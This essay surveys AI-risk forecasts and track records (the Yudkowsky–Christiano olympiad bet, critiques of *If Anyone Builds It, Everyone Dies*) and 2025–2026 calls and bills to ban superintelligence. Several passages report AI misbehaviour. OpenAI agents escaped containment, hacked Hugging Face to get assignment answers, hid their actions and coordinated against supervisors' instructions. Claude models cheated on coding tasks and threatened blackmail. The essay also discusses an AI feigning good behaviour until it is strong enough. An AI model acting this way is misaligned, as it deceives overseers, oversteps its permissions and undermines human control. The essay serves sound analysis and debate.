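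No money was involved. Christiano wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. A bit is a factor of two, and if an event happens, someone who gave it a 16% chance does twice as well as someone who gave it 8%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have done only about 1.1 times as well as Yudkowsky (92% against 84%), which is about an eighth of a bit. The scoring is fair because it gives the larger possible reward to whoever says an unlikely event is more likely than people think.

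In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both scored 35 of 42 points. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

This was a real but modest success, and both men had written down their odds in advance, which is not true of most of the quotations in this history. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would manage it, so he still thought it more likely that none would. Others had given higher odds, including a commenter who said 30%. When Christiano published the terms, a play-money prediction market on the question stood at 58% until one trader pushed it down to 40%. The market was new and behaved oddly, but by the same scoring rule, someone who had said 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by more than Yudkowsky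 beat Christiano.

It is also unclear how relevant the result is to their larger disagreement. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden AI takeoff from 30% to 50%, a large move towards Yudkowsky's view. But he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. In comments collected on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he later attributed his low estimate partly to having competed in the olympiad himself, because he thought people tend to overestimate how hard the problems in their own subject are for machines. He added that progress in mathematics had been faster than about 90% of the outcomes he had considered likely.

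Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Neither model solved the sixth, which was much harder. Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, so he judged what would be hard for AI better than the lost bet suggests.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

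In April 2022 Yudkowsky published his "death with dignity" announcement, which badly frightened some readers although it contained few arguments. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought they were relying too much on Yudkowsky's reputation. In a post that June, he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about AI for a long time.

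Garfinkel supported this with the nanotechnology date, the plan to build AGI and the debate with Hanson, along with two more disputable cases:

- **The early case for doom.** Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of disaster at around 50% by the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time had too many gaps to justify this, and relied on a very sudden takeoff that many researchers have since come to doubt.
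- **Coherence arguments.** In 2016 Yudkowsky gave a prominent place to a theorem about rational choice. It says that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they were maximising a single score. Critics replied that this puts hardly any limits on how an AI would behave, since almost any behaviour maximises some score.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better, and saw about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. After a long discussion, he wrote that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion and might drop the example about coherence. He said he had read many old papers and mailing-list posts and used the cases that came to mind first. But he still believed the record showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also rejected a comparison between the nanotechnology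 essay and a silly school essay, because few young people found an organisation and devote years to preventing a disaster they have predicted.

Garfinkel had heard people claim that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good, and thought Yudkowsky had encouraged it. A list of errors chosen because they were errors can refute that claim, though it can't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong.

Richard Ngo, whose alignment paper the pause letter later cited, thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that most people with clean records have never said anything bold enough to be wrong, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone working out new ideas in an unfamiliar field. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views, since so many researchers had moved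 towards them.

Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are separate skills. By 2022 the people he was writing for already took the danger seriously, so they needed to know whether the chance of disaster was nearer 5% or 99%. Another participant gave an example of how the answer would greatly change a funder's spending. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with one case in two if the risk from AI is 50%.

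Ngo's reply is a good one, and Yudkowsky still deserves a good deal of credit for insisting that AGI mattered when few people did and for identifying problems that much of the field now works on. But Ngo defended him by setting aside his probabilities, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses a very high one. Yudkowsky's record as a pioneer is a reason to read the book's argument closely, but a much weaker reason to share its confidence.

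Some of Yudkowsky's supporters also complained of a double standard. When he claimed to have foreseen things, critics had answered that only numerical forecasts count as a track record, but the same critics then welcomed Garfinkel's list, which was also mostly not numerical. The supporters were right to object. Applied to both sides, the critics' rule excludes most of the Hanson debate and the remarks about neural networks. It leaves mainly a range of dates for the Singularity that was wrong and an olympiad forecast that was better than Christiano's.

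### The technology changed and the conclusion did not

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, also worries about superintelligent AI, but thought the book was a step backwards. In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) points out that Yudkowsky formed his view between about 2005 and 2008, when he imagined that people would program AIs by hand. Companies now train neural networks, a completely different process, but the book comes to the same conclusion.

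Collier's best example is the chapter arguing that companies grow AIs rather than craft them, so nobody can specify what the AIs will want. Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that an AI would end up with alien values, although he then expected people to craft it. He thought its values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. Collier argues that if this is still the reason, how companies build today's models hardly matters. If the training method does matter, the authors should consider evidence against their view, such as that the models learn from human writing and that developers have made hostile outbursts like those of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot very rare.

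Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that almost any goal would make a superintelligence dangerous, whether a programmer wrote the goal or training produced it. They could be right about both kinds of AI, just as an engineer who thinks a bridge design is unsafe in steel may also be right that it is unsafe in concrete. But people will start to wonder whether the engineer would consider any material safe.

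This reply saves the argument but weakens the foresight claim. If the conclusion would have been the same for hand-written programs, the success of neural networks does not confirm it. The authors' early interest in AI also does not show that they understood the machines companies later built, because they had different machines in mind.

Collier also complains that the book hardly defends the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky once expected AIs to pass almost instantly from a village idiot's level to Einstein's, but they have spent years in between. Speed matters to the authors' claim that humanity will get only one attempt at alignment, because if AI improves gradually, people may be able to learn from systems that are dangerous but not yet unstoppable.

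Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not require a fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed. Yudkowsky is partly right, since a slow takeoff would not help if an AI pretended to be well-behaved until it was strong enough to stop. But without a fast takeoff it is harder to be certain of disaster, because researchers would have more time to catch an AI doing this.

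### The charge that nobody can test the thesis

Adam Becker, reviewing the book in The Atlantic, wrote that its authors "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, went further and compared the authors' method to theology. Barnett and his co-authors have a stake in the dispute, since they published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and began it by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world with their work.

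Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that AI with today's abilities would be so easy to make friendly. They say that whenever something surprising happened, the pair said their theory had been compatible with it all along. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to take a chatbot's friendliness as evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anyone. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe this without some sign of it.

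The book's online supplement cites evidence from real models, including Claude cheating on programming tasks and threatening blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots drawing users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues find the behaviour rare and all too human. A commenter replied that an AI could be dangerous without alien drives, since a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish drives would be dangerous too.

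Barnett and colleagues say that human-like misbehaviour is evidence against the theory. If so, the theory does predict something about present models, which counts against calling it "unfalsifiable". Their stronger point is that Yudkowsky and Soares seldom say in advance which observations would lower their estimate of the danger.

Another commenter defended the book's reliance on reasoning, arguing that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so it would be foolish to ignore a sound argument merely because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. This is correct, and governments often have to act on such arguments. But if years of well-behaved models are weak evidence against the book's thesis because the real test comes later, then for the same reason the arrival of capable models is weak evidence for it.

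Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a better test. Besides the olympiad question, they looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky could also make a surprising prediction. Yudkowsky suggested that the world economy would not double within four years before the world ended, and that nobody would spend $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, but it was unclear how he could collect his winnings before the world changed completely or ended. They found no clear disagreement of this kind that events would settle sooner.

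## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the 2026 bill to ban it

About a month after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the Future of Life Institute released a similar demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. In the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), one signatory used the book's title to sum up the danger.

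The Future of Life Institute lists the Statement under 22 September 2025, which is probably when its staff settled the wording. The public first saw it on 22 October, when Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). According to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), more than 700 people had signed by then. The Institute later listed 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter received.

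The famous signatories fall into two groups that roughly match the two conditions. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are qualified to judge whether scientists know how to control a superintelligence. Most of the others, such as Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, have no expertise in AI, but their signatures show that people who agree on little else dislike the idea of superintelligence.

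The Institute also published a national US poll. Its press release, which it republished the following March as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% must include anyone who was undecided and anyone who would accept a race under some rules, so 64% is the fairer number to quote.

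### How little history the Institute used

In 2023 the Institute had supported its demand with research, company statements and precedents for a pause. By 2025 it had two and a half more years of history to draw on but used almost none of it. The paragraph of context beneath the Statement mentions only that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade and that this has raised concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. The quotations in the press release all seem to come from people speaking in support of the launch.

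The Institute could easily have claimed foresight, because three people named in the press release, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, had issued a joint warning about AI with Stephen Hawking in 2014. The press release doesn't mention this, or that the labs had ignored the Institute's own call for a pause. The Center for AI Safety, not the Institute, presented the Statement as building on earlier letters, including the Center's own from 2023. The Institute may have learned from the Center's letter that people find less to object to in a short text with no history in it.

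No lab leader is cited by name as a witness to the danger, but Russell cited them as a group. He said the Statement simply asked for adequate precautions, since the developers themselves saw "a significant chance" that their technology would wipe people out. Legg's old estimate of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" would count as significant, but the lab heads who signed the extinction statement did not attach a probability to it. Another supporter, Mark Beall, thought it prudent to listen when technology leaders build doomsday bunkers. A bunker is evidence that its owner fears a disaster, but not necessarily one caused by AI, since it would be at least as useful in a nuclear war.

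Russell also said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the Statement uses the word "prohibition". He presumably meant that developers could end the prohibition by showing that their systems were safe. The politicians who took up the idea dropped that condition.

### Executives' words in a Senate bill

Five months later, in March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) include the history that the Institute left out. They quote the pause letter at length, as well as the 2025 Statement and a series of executives and scientists. Most of the main figures quoted on catastrophe or a slowdown had said something similar before.

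| Witness | What the findings cite | Earlier public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI is "far more dangerous than nukes" (2018); he would slow AI down if he could (2025) | 2014 |
| Altman | Leading developers of superintelligence need "some degree of coordination" (2023) | 2015 |
| Hassabis | He would support a pause if other companies and countries paused (2026) | November 2022, against moving fast and breaking things |
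| Amodei | He would favour trying to slow down if other countries did (2026) | July 2023, to the Senate |
| Hinton | A 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes people out (no date given) | 2015, on control; 2023, as an urgent danger |
| Bengio | His support for the 2025 Statement | 2023, on loss of control |

Sanders mostly chose recent remarks over the oldest ones. This makes the list less dramatic but more persuasive, because Musk, Hassabis and Amodei were running AI companies when they made these remarks in 2025 and 2026. Their statements are therefore admissions in a way that Altman's 2015 sentence was not. Hassabis and Amodei attached the condition that others slow down too, and the findings fairly include it. The bill would partly meet this condition by stopping exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

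Altman's sentence fits less well under its heading of calls for regulation and "reasonable pauses". He was writing about how to ensure that the development of superintelligence goes smoothly, so he took for granted that companies would build it.

Another list in the findings, of people who "have warned about catastrophic consequences", is much looser. It includes Jeff Bezos, for reportedly planning to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots, and Mark Zuckerberg, for building a data centre the size of Manhattan. Both entries describe business plans rather than warnings, though critics may find the plans alarming.

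The same list includes some checkable forecasts. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. He said this before the bill's introduction, so the period ends by September 2027. Wiener was also confident about machines and jobs, and he was wrong. If Suleyman turns out to be as wrong, opponents will be able to quote the bill against its sponsor.

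### What the ban would cover

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The prohibition would be permanent, whereas the Statement's could be lifted once scientists and the public agreed. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the United States would seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

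*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The Institute had meant AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system about as good as an ordinary professional at many kinds of work would fall under the sponsors' definition but not the Institute's. The warnings the sponsors rely on mostly concern the stronger kind of system, so they provide less support for a ban on the weaker kind.

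The bill also covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said today's models can do this, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models already in use. The article objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. But laws often ban very dangerous things on that basis, and anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be impossible to stop has to act before it exists. The article's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because the bill threatens prison for reckless violations yet covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.

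### Promises as evidence

For the September bill, Sanders and Casar relied more on companies' promises than on old warnings. Sanders's office noted in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models if its technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025, Meta had said it would "stop development" in similar circumstances, and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development". Common Dreams reported that Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to "stand by your word".

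This is a good use of old documents, because a company can have a duty to keep its promises to the public even if nobody there foresaw anything. But each promise depends on a condition, and the company decides whether events have met it, as with OpenAI's "at some point" in 2023. The bill would give that decision to a regulator. The sponsors' claim that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps was a little harsh on OpenAI, which paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

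The sponsors also used that attack as evidence. They described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They printed three of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective". The agents had exchanged tens of thousands, so these three may not be representative, just as a few striking lines from a 1951 lecture may not be. The attack is well established without them.

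Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His statement goes against his interests more clearly than a chief executive's does, because he gains little from making his employer's product sound powerful.

### Sanders's speech and the bill's prospects

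In his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders illustrated the danger with HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When he later introduced the September bill, he said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." Many scientists have said so, but LeCun disagrees, and the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%.

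On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he admitted to being "not an expert" and told Congress to listen to people who were, including some of the "godfathers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders calls AI a national emergency, seeks development ban* (Mullick, 2026) reports that he cited Hinton and Bengio, among others, and drew attention to warnings from Amodei and Musk. Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." Szilard had reasoned similarly about the nuclear chain reaction. This argument can hold even if no one has a good record of prediction, as long as the danger is likely enough and the downsides of the precaution are small enough.

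Sanders's comparisons were weaker. He said officials would investigate a toy maker whose product had killed children and shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, but in both cases somebody has already been hurt. A new drug would have been a closer match, since a company has to show it is safe before selling it. Sanders also said that recent failures in banking, air travel and email might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns, though the Trump administration said the failures were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

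The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends, but the Democrats won both chambers in November and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. Casar also wants a "skinny bill" that would only restrict AI from building better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, so even a bill that passed both chambers might not become law.

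### Opponents' use of the past

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A hoax is a deliberate deception, and the history of these warnings is good evidence that the people who gave them were sincere, though they may have been mistaken. Wiener published his concerns in 1960, when nobody could raise money by promising superintelligence, and Bengio gave up a comforting view of his own work.

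The charge that this is an old panic is more serious because it allows that the people giving the warnings may be sincere. Pessimists Archive made the charge by presenting Wiener as the original alarmist. It is strongest against the data-centre bill's predictions about jobs, since Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment did not come true. It is weaker against the fear of losing control of a superintelligence, because no earlier generation had machines capable enough to test that fear.

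Other opponents don't need to dispute the old warnings. In a response published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, its president, Daniel Castro, accepted that advanced AI raises real questions but called a ban "a profound mistake", arguing that it would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower prices. The Future of Life Institute had tried to answer this objection by saying that people could have useful AI tools without superintelligence. Castro's objection is stronger against the bill, because the bill defines superintelligence broadly and would also pause work on less advanced systems.

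In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine its effects. They would rather make society more resilient. Wiener's predictions about automation fit their view well, since he was right that machines would learn but wrong about how fast factories would adopt them. The attack on Hugging Face fits it less well, because the agents did not wait for an organisation to adopt them.

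### What the advances of 2026 confirm

The recent results in mathematics confirm forecasts of capability. AI systems have proved VP ≠ VNP and, in November 2026, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In early December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported. Good's prediction that machines would do first-rate intellectual work now looks right in this field, though decades late. When Bengio signed the Statement, he said that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years, which also looks sound so far. But the results don't confirm warnings about harm or loss of control, because a system can find a proof without harming anyone or resisting its makers.

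Hacking is closer to the danger experts warned about. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for one of the models was $168. Staff had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. The result still confirms Google DeepMind's warning, quoted in the Right to Warn letter, that future systems might be able to mount cyberattacks. It does not confirm warnings about loss of control, because the models were doing what the testers had asked.

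Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Wiener and Russell had both argued that a machine might pursue an objective in ways its makers never wanted, and this incident is a clear example.

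The agents were trying to complete an assignment, not to take over, so the attack is only weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do. LeCun could point out that OpenAI learned from the failure, since it reported in October that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models, and Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would need less than two weeks.
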